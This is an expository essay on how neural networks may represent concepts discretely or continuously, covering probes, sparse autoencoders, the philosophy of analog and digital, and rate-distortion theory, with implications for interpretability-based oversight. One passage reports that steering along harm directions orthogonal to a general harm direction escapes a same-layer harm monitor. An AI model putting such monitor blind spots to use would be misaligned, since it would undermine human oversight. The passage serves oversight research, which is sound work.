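# Discrete and Continuous Concept Representations in Neural Networks, and What Each Means for Oversight

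## Activations, concepts and the three jobs of oversight

A neural network turns its input into numbers, passes those numbers through a series of layers, and produces an output. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. To do this well, it has to distinguish many things, such as French from English, Tuesday from Friday, and a request for a bread recipe from a request for bomb-making instructions. A *concept* is a property or category that a model distinguishes in this way. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for concepts, and for the computations that use them, inside trained networks.

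A network may represent a concept as one of a limited set of separate states, like a light switch, or as a position that varies smoothly, like a dimmer. People who want to oversee AI systems by looking inside them need to know which, because a method designed for one kind of representation can give wrong answers about the other.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one list of numbers for each token and update that list layer by layer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point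 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

A transformer layer reads the current list, computes an update, and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Whatever layer 3 adds is therefore still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. This makes the residual stream work as a shared channel between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers wrote information into small parts of the stream, which later layers read.

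None of the 4,096 numbers comes with a label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that a single number in a large language model seems rarely to match a single concept, such as French or cooking. A single unit of the network (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, and a neuron that stands for one concept is called *monosemantic*.

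### The linear representation hypothesis

If concepts do not line up with individual numbers, they may still line up with *directions*. A direction is a fixed arrow of length 1 in activation space, and an activation can lie a long way along it or hardly at all. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a sum of a few concept directions, each multiplied by a strength:

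*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + … = Σ *aᵢvᵢ*

Here *x* is the activation, *vᵢ* is the direction for concept *i*, and *aᵢ* is how strongly that concept is present. For any one piece of text, nearly all the strengths are zero.

A small example shows how this works. Shrink the activation from 4,096 numbers to four, and suppose that the model has these three directions:

- French: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)
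- question: (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0)
- cooking: (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose someone asks, in French, how long to bake a loaf, and the active concepts are French with strength 10, question with strength 5 and cooking with strength 5. Their contributions are (6, 8, 0, 0), (4, −3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4), which add up to the activation (10, 5, 3, 4). No single number in the activation represents French. The second number, for example, is 5 because French adds 8 and question subtracts 3. We can still recover the strength of French by multiplying the activation by the French direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Doing the same with the question and cooking directions gives 5 and 5. These results are exact because the three directions are at right angles to one another.

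The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is older than today's language models. Researchers working with word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, noticed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction. Researchers have disputed how far that pattern extends ever since. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that one well-known set of embeddings had 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a loop. The weak version has plenty of support but is so loose that hardly anything could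 refute it. They propose treating linearity as a claim about a specific model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. This seems right, and it makes sweeping statements that "models represent concepts linearly" hard to assess.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model very probably distinguishes more concepts than that. A *feature* is a unit into which researchers decompose activations, usually a direction with a strength. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature produces a faint false reading along the directions of its neighbors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If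 only the first feature is active, with strength 4, the readings are 4, −2 and −2, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are active with strength 4, they cancel, and the readings are all zero, just as they are when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once. Under that condition, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and recover may grow exponentially with its number of dimensions.

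### Tools for finding and changing concepts

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one concept from activations. To train a *linear probe*, they collect activations from texts with and without the concept, then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that, for an activation vector *x*, *w* · *x* + *b* is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.

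The weights of a good probe don't have to point along the concept's own direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose cat is (1, 0), happy is (0.6, 0.8), and a text has cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 5. The activation is then (5, 4). Measuring along the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because happy contributes 3. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) is unaffected by happy and gives 5 − 3 = 2.

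A probe's results also depend on its user picking the right concept. Lee and colleagues describe work on a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white scored between 62% and 75%. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

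Probing shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. *Steering* tests this directly. Researchers change an activation, usually by adding a multiple of a direction, *x*′ = *x* + *αd*, and observe the effect on the output. They often compute *d* as the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on similar texts without it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes a model that kept including Chinese in its answer to an English prompt. When the team suppressed a strongly active direction associated with Chinese, the answer stayed in English.

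Both methods start from a concept that somebody has already named, but *principal component analysis* doesn't need one. It finds the direction along which a large collection of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It can never return more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot give every feature in superposition its own direction. It also ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may have little to do with meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models the first component alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause was a few enormous values that models produce at certain positions, often with little relation to what the text is about.

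A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features in superposition. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. The encoder computes a strength for every direction, or *atom*, in a large dictionary and sets all but a few of these strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its atom and adds the results, plus a constant offset, to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so that only a few atoms are active and the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, stays small.

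Qwen3.5-9B, like the Llama model above, has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. For each layer, *Qwen-Scope* supplies dictionaries of about 65,000 atoms and allows either 50 or 100 of them to be active on a given token. With the limit at 50, the 4,096 unlabeled numbers become a list of 50 atoms and their strengths. The rebuilt activation has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers disagree about whether the atoms match the model's own concepts.

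The usual score for such a reconstruction is *variance explained*:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average activation scores 0. A high score can mislead when one component holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. That component held all but about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of the rest lowered the score by only 0.04 percentage points. Another check is to run the model on the reconstructions and measure how much worse its predictions get. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a test of this kind on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million atoms, in which the model's predictions dropped to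 the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Reading, verifying and communicating

These tools have three jobs in human oversight. *Reading* is finding out which concept is active and how strongly. A monitor does this when it flags toxic text based on the activations of a few SAE atoms.

*Verifying* means establishing that a claim about the model's concepts holds, and it demands more. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The first is that an activation carries some information about a feature. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, and the third is that researchers have found its actual direction. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the original without changing the model's behavior, and the fifth is that changing the feature changes behavior as the account predicts. The sixth and highest is that the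 account correctly predicts cases that nobody used in building it. Evidence for a claim at one level does not necessarily support a claim at another.

Verification also covers claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model has no representation of being under test. A failed probe does not prove such a claim. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two features share a single dimension, one raising the activation and the other lowering it. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each feature, however rarely they occur together. A decoder with one simple nonlinear step approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. Someone who tried only the linear probe might conclude that the model barely represented either feature.

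*Communicating* is conveying the concept to a person. The usual method is to collect passages in which an atom is strongly active and have a language model write a short description of what they share. The philosopher Tim Räz argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that a set of examples does not determine the meaning of a concept. Researchers had found a neuron in an image classifier that seemed to detect airplanes, but it may instead have been detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit ordinary photographs of airfields, so an overseer who relies on the word "airplane" will discover the difference only on an unusual image.

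An overseer who wants to know whether a model classifies a request as harmful needs different methods depending on how the model represents harm. If the model represents it as a yes or no, the overseer only needs to detect which one. If the model represents a degree of harm, the overseer has to measure it and decide at what level to step in. If the model represents many kinds of harm as different positions, with fraud in one place and violence in another, a single measurement misses part of that information.

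In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weights, which supports the idea of a single gauge of harm. But after they removed each probe's direction from the activations, a newly trained probe still worked well. Their harmless examples came from a general-purpose set of instructions, so the shared direction may partly reflect the difference between two sources of text.

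Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for this with closely matched pairs, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and one for growing heirloom tomatoes indoors. In three models, they computed one direction for harm in general and one for each of 11 kinds of harm, then removed the general part from each of the 11. They added each remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. For most kinds, the answers changed little. For hate, harassment and violence, the Qwen model's share of "yes" answers rose by 60.6 percentage points, although the same change made it refuse only 1% of harmless requests. Because the remainders are at right angles to the general direction, a gauge of general harm at the same layer would not detect the addition itself. In separate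 tests, later layers usually turned part of it into general harm, so a gauge at a later layer might have detected it.

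## What "discrete" and "continuous" can mean

Whether a model represents harm as a yes or no or as a matter of degree is at least four separate questions, and their answers can differ. Maley (2018), in *Clarifying the Continuous and the Discrete*, argues that "discrete" and "continuous" are mutually exclusive. If so, a representation that seems to be both must be discrete in one respect and continuous in another.

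The voltage of a transistor, the tiny electrical switch in a computer chip, can take any value within a range, but the computer treats it as a 0 or a 1. Katz (2015), in *Analog representations and their users*, quotes the philosopher John Haugeland on how engineers manage this. A detector reads anything above about 2.5 volts as high and anything lower as low, and the circuits that feed it produce only voltages very close to 0 or 5. A signal of 4.9 volts therefore means the same as one of 5.1, and a signal of 2.6 should never occur. To maintain this separation, a computer's circuits have to keep pushing signals toward the high or low extreme at many points, as Lavagnino notes in *Digital and Analog Texts*.

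The voltage could take any value in a continuous range, but the voltages that occur form two groups. The rest of the circuit responds to the voltage in a step, and two symbols are enough to describe everything the circuit uses. Each fact corresponds to a different sense of "discrete" or "continuous" that also applies to concepts in a neural network.

### Four senses

*Values* are a property of the concept itself, so they can be described without looking inside the model. A concept is discrete in its values if there is a gap between each value and the next, as with weekdays, and continuous if its values fill a range, as with temperature. A discrete concept can have infinitely many values. For example, the whole numbers go on forever, but there is no whole number between 41 and 42.

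*Layout* is about which parts of activation space the model uses. One way to test it is to collect activations from many texts in which the concept occurs and link every pair closer together than some distance ε. If the links join everything into one piece, the layout is continuous at that scale, because there is a path of small steps from any activation to any other. If several pieces remain, it is discrete. Any such claim has to state the scale, because a small enough ε splits any finite collection into single points and a large enough one joins everything. Clusters are convincing when the number of pieces stays the same over a wide range of ε. Activations also carry a lot of unrelated information, so researchers usually have to pick out the few directions that matter for the concept before they look for clusters.

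*Effect* is about what later layers do with an activation. Take activations *x*₀ and *x*₁ from two texts, one that the model answers and one that it refuses, and move in a straight line between them:

*x*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁, with *t* going from 0 to 1

An effect is continuous if the output changes gradually, and discrete if the output barely changes for long stretches and then changes quickly. Networks mostly use functions without true jumps, so in practice the difference is one of steepness. Suppose the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − 0.5))), where *k* sets the steepness. With *k* = 2, the probability rises steadily from 27% to 73% as *t* goes from 0 to 1. With *k* = 40, it stays below 2% until *t* = 0.4 and is above 98% from *t* = 0.6 onward. Later layers of a network can produce this kind of step by drawing together the points in a region, which researchers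 call a *basin*.

*Inventory* is about the whole layer rather than a single concept. It is discrete if a finite list of units describes everything the model represents in that layer. This definition alone is too easy to satisfy, because the 4,096 numbers in a Llama activation are already a finite list of units with strengths, and they describe every activation perfectly. The claim becomes interesting only if each unit must also stand for one concept and only a few units can be active at once. With these requirements, it is roughly the strong feature hypothesis.

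It also matters whether the description includes the strengths. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and a unit of a sparse autoencoder as on whenever its strength is above zero. Each concept gets its own combination of units. By the paper's formula, 100 units can cover at most 100 concepts if each concept uses one unit, 5,050 if each uses up to two, and 166,750 if each uses up to three. The real number may be lower, because different combinations can pick out the same examples. The number of combinations is always finite, while a range of temperatures contains infinitely many values. A finite list of units can therefore describe a continuous concept exactly only if the strengths carry part of the information.

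### Weekdays, line lengths and strengths

The days of the week are seven separate values, and in some models their representations seem to lie on a circle. The circle shows which days are adjacent, with Tuesday next to Wednesday and Sunday next to Monday. Seven tight clusters arranged in a circle are still discrete, and the representation becomes continuous only if activations also fill the gaps between them, perhaps because of phrases like "late Tuesday night".

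The circle also doesn't determine whether the effect is discrete or continuous. As a researcher moves an activation from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model might shift probability gradually, giving each day half at the midpoint, or it might stick with Tuesday until just past the midpoint and then switch. The inventory could be seven on-off units or two units with varying strengths. Two are enough because, for days numbered *n* = 0 to 6, the pair cos(2π*n*/7) and sin(2π*n*/7) identifies each day.

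A model that continues a text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters it has already put on the line. The count is always a whole number, but 41 and 42 call for nearly the same behavior, and their activations may lie so close together that the counts form a connected curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe the counts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku both as a family of discrete features and as positions on a continuous curve. They regard both as valid descriptions of the same thing. The model must eventually make a discrete choice about whether to start a new line, but the layers before that choice can work with a smooth estimate.

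An ordinary feature, like the French direction in the earlier example, is either off or on with some strength. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even a "discrete" feature has a magnitude, so geometrically it is a ray, a half-line starting at zero. Whether there is a gap between off and on depends on which strengths occur. If the strength of the French feature is always either 0 or between 8 and 12, there is a clear gap. If borrowed words and French surnames produce weaker strengths that trail off toward zero, there is no clear gap. A sparse autoencoder can hide this difference because its encoder sets weak strengths to exactly zero, which separates off from on even when the model has no such separation.

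| Case | Values | Layout | Effect | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Seven separate days | Seven clusters, perhaps around a circle, or a connected ring if activations fill the gaps | Could be a blend of two days or a switch | Seven on-off units, or two with strengths |
| Characters in a line | Whole numbers | Possibly a connected curve | Possibly smooth at first, then a step at the line break | One unit per count, or fewer with overlapping ranges and strengths |
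| Feature with a strength | Zero or any positive number | A ray, with or without a gap above zero | Could be proportional or a threshold | One unit, plus its strength |
| Transistor | A range of voltages, standing for 0 or 1 | Two clusters, near 0 and 5 volts | A step at about 2.5 volts | Two symbols |

Only the transistor has a definite answer in every column, because engineers designed it to have one. Finding the answers for the others requires measurement.

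### Analog and digital

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about the closely related distinction between "analog" and "digital". Their accounts are useful here mainly because these philosophers disagree about what the distinction is for.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) bases the distinction between analog and digital representation on the values a representation can take. For Goodman, analog representation is dense, meaning that between any two marks there could be a third, standing for something in between. A pressure gauge with a smoothly moving pointer is a typical example. Digital representation is differentiated, meaning that a reader can, at least in theory, tell exactly which mark they are looking at and what it represents.

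Katz finds a slip in Goodman's definition. Every measuring instrument fails to separate some two pointer positions that are too close together. But the definition fixes the two positions first, and for any two positions, some conceivable instrument could separate them. Read literally, the definition makes the gauge differentiated, and nothing counts as analog. Katz instead asks what a user can tell apart in practice, so the same gauge may be analog for one user and not for another.

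Lewis objects in *Analog and Digital* (1971) that density does not distinguish analog from digital representation. Suppose a computer represents the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. The operator might set the resistance with a sliding contact, which moves smoothly, or with a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. Lewis counts both as analog rather than digital, even though the switch has a finite number of settings, because in both an amount of resistance stands for a number.

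On Lewis's account, a digital representation uses many combinations of a few units that each have few values. With 36 voltages, each read as 1 if positive and 0 if negative, a machine can represent 2³⁶ numbers, about 69 billion. Lewis also restricts how the voltages are distributed, requiring them to stay away from zero, where a digit would change.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, comes closest to the effect sense of "discrete". He calls a game or formal system digital if nothing outside it matters, every position is perfectly definite, and anyone can check a move in a finite number of steps. The pawns in a chess set may all be different figurines, but they are all pawns because the rules allow them the same moves. Similarly, two activations can be far apart and still count as the same state if they have the same effect on later layers. Another of Haugeland's accounts, which Katz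 quotes, also involves inventory, because it adds a set of types that a device can write and read back reliably.

A system can treat two states as the same even when they differ measurably. Lavagnino quotes an account of hard disks in which a 1 written over an old 0 comes out at about 0.95, and a 1 written over an old 1 at about 1.05. The disk's normal circuitry reads both as 1, but special equipment can detect the difference and recover the overwritten data. Similarly, a probe on a language model may find fine gradations in an activation that the model never uses.

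The main reason to take Katz's emphasis on users seriously is that the same object can represent a number digitally for one user and in analog form for another. In one of Katz's examples, the amounts of water in a row of cups spell out a number digit by digit, and the water's temperature in degrees equals the same number. Two cups holding 2 and 7 ounces at 27 °C are a digital representation for someone who measures the ounces and an analog one for someone who measures the temperature. *On representing information* (Frigerio, Giordani and Mari, 2013) likewise ties the distinction to coding systems rather than to the physical material that carries the code. A model's activations have at least two users, the later layers and the overseer, and they may use different properties of the activations. Effect, as defined above, concerns only the later layers.

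Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, applies the words differently, to how a signal carries a fact. A signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing in question, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what color the cup is.

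Dretske's main example is a speedometer that can register 100 speeds, connected to a device that plays one of four tones to tell a new driver which gear to use. One tone covers everything from 25 to 49 miles per hour, so 32 and 43 produce the same tone. If all speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries about 6.6 bits of information and that tone carries 2. This account covers the part of effect that involves discarding differences. It does not cover gaps, since even a perfectly smooth pointer carries its own exact reading in digital form. The account is useful for oversight when thinking about harm, because an activation that means "fraud" carries, in analog form, the fact that the request is harmful, and a yes-or-no monitor keeps that fact and discards the rest.

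Maley's more recent *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* defines analog representation by order. A quantity in the representation must rise when the thing it represents rises, at least down to some resolution, and must never move in the opposite direction. The quantity may move in jumps, like the second hand of a watch that ticks once a second. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) also describes historical analog computers that were discrete. On this view, character counts that run in order along a curve are analog even if there is empty space between 41 and 42. If a model scattered the counts at random, they could form just as many clusters but would not be analog. Clusters and order therefore need separate tests, and an overseer who wants to interpolate between known examples needs the representation to be ordered.

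### Does thought need discrete representations?

The philosopher Eric Dietrich and the psychologist Arthur Markman argued in 2003 that cognition requires discrete representations. They were arguing against dynamicists, who describe the mind as a system that changes continuously and often reject talk of representations altogether. In *In Defense of Representation*, Markman and Dietrich (2000) had replied that such critics were really objecting to particular properties of representations. Eliasmith (2001), in *Attractive and In-Discrete*, also questioned how much continuity matters to cognition.

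A blog post, *In which I finish talking about discrete computational representations* (2010), summarizes their starting point. Representations are internal states that stand between input and behavior, and they get their content from their links to the outside world and to one another. A discrete representation is one that is uniquely identifiable and has a gap around it, so that "cat" does not shade gradually into "tiger". The core of the argument then comes down to three premises:

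1. Thinking requires sorting inputs into categories.
2. A system that sorts its inputs must have a distinct internal state for each category.
3. Distinct internal states are discrete, with gaps between them.

If all three hold, thinking requires discrete representations.

Premise 1 covers only some of what minds do. It fits recognizing a daffodil, and Dretske makes a similar claim about cognition in general. It fits catching a ball much less well, because the hand has to adjust by degrees. Keeping a running estimate of how much room is left on a line is more like catching a ball than recognizing a daffodil.

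Dretske's speedometer is a counterexample to premise 2, at least if the distinct states are supposed to exist throughout the system. Its tones sort speeds into four categories, but the pointer that drives them moves smoothly. The system has to divide speeds into categories somewhere before it responds, but it can do so at the last step. Similarly, a language model normally ends each step by producing one token, which is a discrete output, but we can't infer from this whether the activations at layer 15 form clusters.

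Premise 3 conflates being different with being separated by a gap. The mercury in a good thermometer stands at measurably different heights at 41.3 and 41.4 degrees, although it can also stop anywhere in between. A gap protects against noise, which is a good reason for an engineer to want one, and training might favor gaps for the same reason. But that makes the premise a claim about reliability rather than about what thought requires.

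The argument establishes that a system which eventually sorts things into categories must have a discrete effect at some point. It doesn't follow that the layout is discrete, or that a finite inventory covers everything the system represents.

### Two shortcuts that fail

In one sense, everything in a neural network is discrete, because computers store numbers with finite precision. An activation made up of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible states. That number is finite, but it has nearly 20,000 digits.

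Networks store activations as finite-precision numbers, so activations technically vary in tiny steps. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Activations stored this way can still form seven tight clusters or a curve with no visible breaks, just as a digital photograph can show a chessboard or a sunset. Only measurement can show whether their layout has gaps much wider than the rounding steps. A list of all the possible states would be finite but useless as a description, because it would give every activation its own entry without showing what any two have in common. Likewise, in Lewis's switch example, setting a resistance in one-ohm steps doesn't turn it into digits.

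Activations are vectors of real numbers, but a model can still represent concepts discretely because it may use only separate regions of the continuous space available to it. Similarly, a transistor's voltage can vary continuously, but a computer's memory treats it as either 0 or 1.

The inputs to a language model are discrete. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so before its first layer each position in the residual stream can hold only about 128,000 different vectors. After that, each vector can depend on all the preceding text, so many more are possible, since there are about 16 billion sequences of just two tokens. Those vectors might lie in clusters or trace out curves, and either is possible when their coordinates are real numbers. Their effect can also be gradual or abrupt, since a smooth function can be as steep as the refusal curve with *k* = 40. Real-valued coordinates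 are also compatible with a finite inventory. In the linear representation hypothesis, every activation is a vector of real numbers and is also, approximately, a sum of a few directions from a list.

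## What rate-distortion theory says about finite codes

A finite list of codes can describe a continuous quantity only approximately. Rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory, is the study of how good that approximation can be. Several theorems show that the best code for a continuous quantity is discrete under certain conditions, but networks may not meet those conditions. A network's limited capacity is therefore not enough to establish that its concepts must be discrete.

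### Rate and distortion

Let *X* be the quantity to describe and *Y* the reconstruction that somebody gets from the description. *Distortion*, *D*, is the average error, usually the average of (*X* − *Y*)². *Rate*, *R*, is the cost of the description in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The *mutual information* *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information that keeps the average error within *D*:

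*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *Y*), over all ways of producing *Y* from *X* with average error at most *D*

The ways of producing *Y* from *X* include random ones, in which the same *X* can lead to different values of *Y*. As Cover and Thomas (1991) explain in *Elements of Information Theory*, *R*(*D*) also limits real codes. For a long run of independent values, a code with error *D* needs at least *R*(*D*) bits per value, and some codes come arbitrarily close to this minimum.

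If *X* follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², then for errors up to σ²

*R*(*D*) = ½ log₂(σ²/*D*)

Each extra bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter. With 1 bit per value, the limit is an error of 0.25σ².

The best one-bit code for a single value does worse than that, with an error of about 0.363σ². It records whether *X* is above or below zero and reconstructs *X* as the average of the values on that side, about 0.8σ or −0.8σ.

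To close the gap, a code has to handle many values together. With 100 bits for 100 values, coding each value separately puts the 2¹⁰⁰ possible reconstructions at the corners of a 100-dimensional cube. A joint code has the same number of reconstructions but can put them anywhere, and its error can approach 0.25σ² as more values are coded together at one bit each. This works even when the values are independent. Cover and Thomas illustrate this with an elephant and a chicken, which can be described more efficiently together than separately.

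Rate-distortion theory doesn't guarantee that an efficient code will be easy to read. An activation carries many quantities at once, and a network that encoded them jointly would save bits, but no single part of the code would stand for one concept.

### A circle cut into arcs

Suppose a concept is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle of radius 1, as the time of day might be. Cut the circle into *N* equal arcs and replace every point by the average position, or centroid, of its arc. The centroid lies slightly inside the circle, at a distance *r* = sin(π/*N*)/(π/*N*) from the center. The average squared error is 1 − *r*², so

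*D* = 1 − (sin(π/*N*)/(π/*N*))²

Seven arcs require log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits and leave an error of about 0.065. Twelve arcs require 3.6 bits and leave an error of 0.023. Going from 12 to 24 arcs adds one bit and cuts the error to 0.0057, about a quarter of its previous value, as in the Gaussian formula.

Points on this circle have a variance of 1, so the seven-arc code has a variance explained of 0.935. The score is high even though the code discards all differences within each arc, which spans more than three hours. A researcher who saw only the score might conclude that the concept had seven values.

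Equal arcs also do worse than the best possible code. At 2.8 bits, the lowest possible error for the circle is about 0.046, and the code that attains it is continuous. It reconstructs each point as a random point on a ring of radius 0.98, usually near the true position. The best reconstructions spread evenly around the ring because no place on the circle is special.

### How codebooks grow with dimension

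A code for time of day, represented as a point on a circle, needs seven entries to keep the error at 0.065. If time of year is added as a second circle, a single list covering every combination needs 49 entries to keep the same error on each circle. With ten circles, the list needs 7¹⁰ entries, or about 282 million.

The same thing happens on any smooth manifold. A code needs roughly (size/ε)^*d* cells of width ε to cover a manifold of dimension *d*. Halving the width doubles the number of cells on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The number of bits needed to identify a cell grows more slowly, by one bit per dimension with each halving.

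*R*(*D*) leads to the same growth. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive that, for small errors, *R*(*D*) for a single quantity rises as ½ log(1/*D*) if the quantity has a probability density with finite relative entropy to a Gaussian. This is supported by the *Shannon lower bound*, an easily calculated lower limit on *R*(*D*). *The Shannon Lower Bound is Asymptotically Tight* (2015) proves that, for a source with a density and finite differential entropy, the gap between the bound and *R*(*D*) shrinks to zero as the allowed error does if and only if the source has finite entropy after rounding to whole numbers.

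The relevant dimension for an activation is that of the manifold it lies on, not the activation's 4,096 coordinates. A loop of weekdays, for example, is one-dimensional however large the space around it. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) extends the Shannon lower bound to sources that lie on a lower-dimensional set inside a larger space.

The size of a finite code can grow exponentially with dimension even when the permitted error is very large. *On Grünbaum's Problem for Symmetric Configurations* (Arman, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) studies how many balls are needed to cover a set of points when each ball is as wide as the whole set. One example is the set of all lists of *n* zeros and ones in which about 21% of the entries are ones. The number of balls needed grows by about 16% with each added dimension, and the paper proves that a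 rate-distortion function gives this growth rate.

A code can avoid the long list by describing each coordinate separately. Ten lists of seven entries make 70 entries, and choosing one from each list gives the same 282 million combinations. The number of entries grows exponentially with the number of coordinates when each entry stands for a complete position, as in a sparse autoencoder that gives every combination of values its own atom. A finite code can therefore have few entries if they combine, but each entry then describes only part of the position.

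### When the best code is discrete

Unlike the results so far, several theorems show that the best code must be discrete in particular settings. "Discrete" here means that the reconstructions or signals the best code uses are separate points, even though a continuous range is available. If those points were a network's activations, its layout would be discrete, but if they were entries in a researcher's dictionary, only the inventory would be discrete.

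Stephen Fix proved the first of these results in a 1977 doctoral thesis. As stated in *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* (Mao, Gray and Linder, 2010), the result is that the best reconstruction of a real-valued quantity with a bounded range uses finitely many values when error is measured by squared error. This holds even if the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

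Arman and colleagues restate Fix's conditions for sources with finitely many values and an error below the variance. Under these conditions, a suitably weighted sum of bell curves centered on the source's values gives a function *C*(*y*) that never exceeds 1 for any possible reconstruction *y*. The best code uses only values of *y* where *C*(*y*) = 1. A sum of bell curves is so smooth that if it equaled 1 at infinitely many points in a bounded interval, it would equal 1 everywhere. But *C*(*y*) fades to zero far from the source's values, so it can equal 1 at only finitely many points.

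Rose (1994), in *A mapping approach to rate-distortion computation and analysis*, dropped the bounded-range assumption and showed that, for a continuous real-valued source and squared error, the best reconstruction is discrete at every error level where *R*(*D*) lies strictly above the Shannon lower bound. Lecture notes titled *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) sketch the reason. If the reconstructions filled any interval, the source's distribution would have to equal the reconstruction's distribution blurred by Gaussian noise of variance *D*. A uniform distribution has sharp edges, which this blurring cannot produce. Blurring a Gaussian this way gives another Gaussian, and the Gaussian is the only source whose best reconstructions are continuous at every positive rate. For other sources, Rose describes new reconstruction points appearing abruptly as the permitted error falls.

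Other theorems concern communication through noise. In 1971 Joel Smith studied a channel whose output is the input plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where the input must stay between −*A* and *A*. According to Wang (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*, Smith proved that exactly one input distribution maximizes the information sent, and that it uses finitely many input levels. If the limit applies to the average squared input instead, the best distribution is Gaussian and therefore continuous.

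*A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) derives how the number of levels in the best input grows as the noise falls. On an interval of length *L*, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the number of levels *K* grows as *L*^(4/3). If the noise falls to an eighth, *L* grows eightfold and *K* sixteenfold, so there are twice as many levels per standard deviation of noise. In the limit of no noise, the levels merge into a continuous range. The discreteness in this problem comes from the ends of the interval. On an infinite line, infinitely close spacing would be best, but on a short interval the best code puts a lot of weight on each end and leaves a gap next to it.

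Wang calls the argument for the 4/3 exponent a "physicist's proof". Other researchers have conjectured that *K* grows in proportion to *A* or to *A* log *A*, and Wang notes that no two groups who ran numerical experiments found the same law. Wang proves that *K* grows faster than *A*, which rules out proportionality to *A* but leaves both *A*^(4/3) and *A* log *A* possible.

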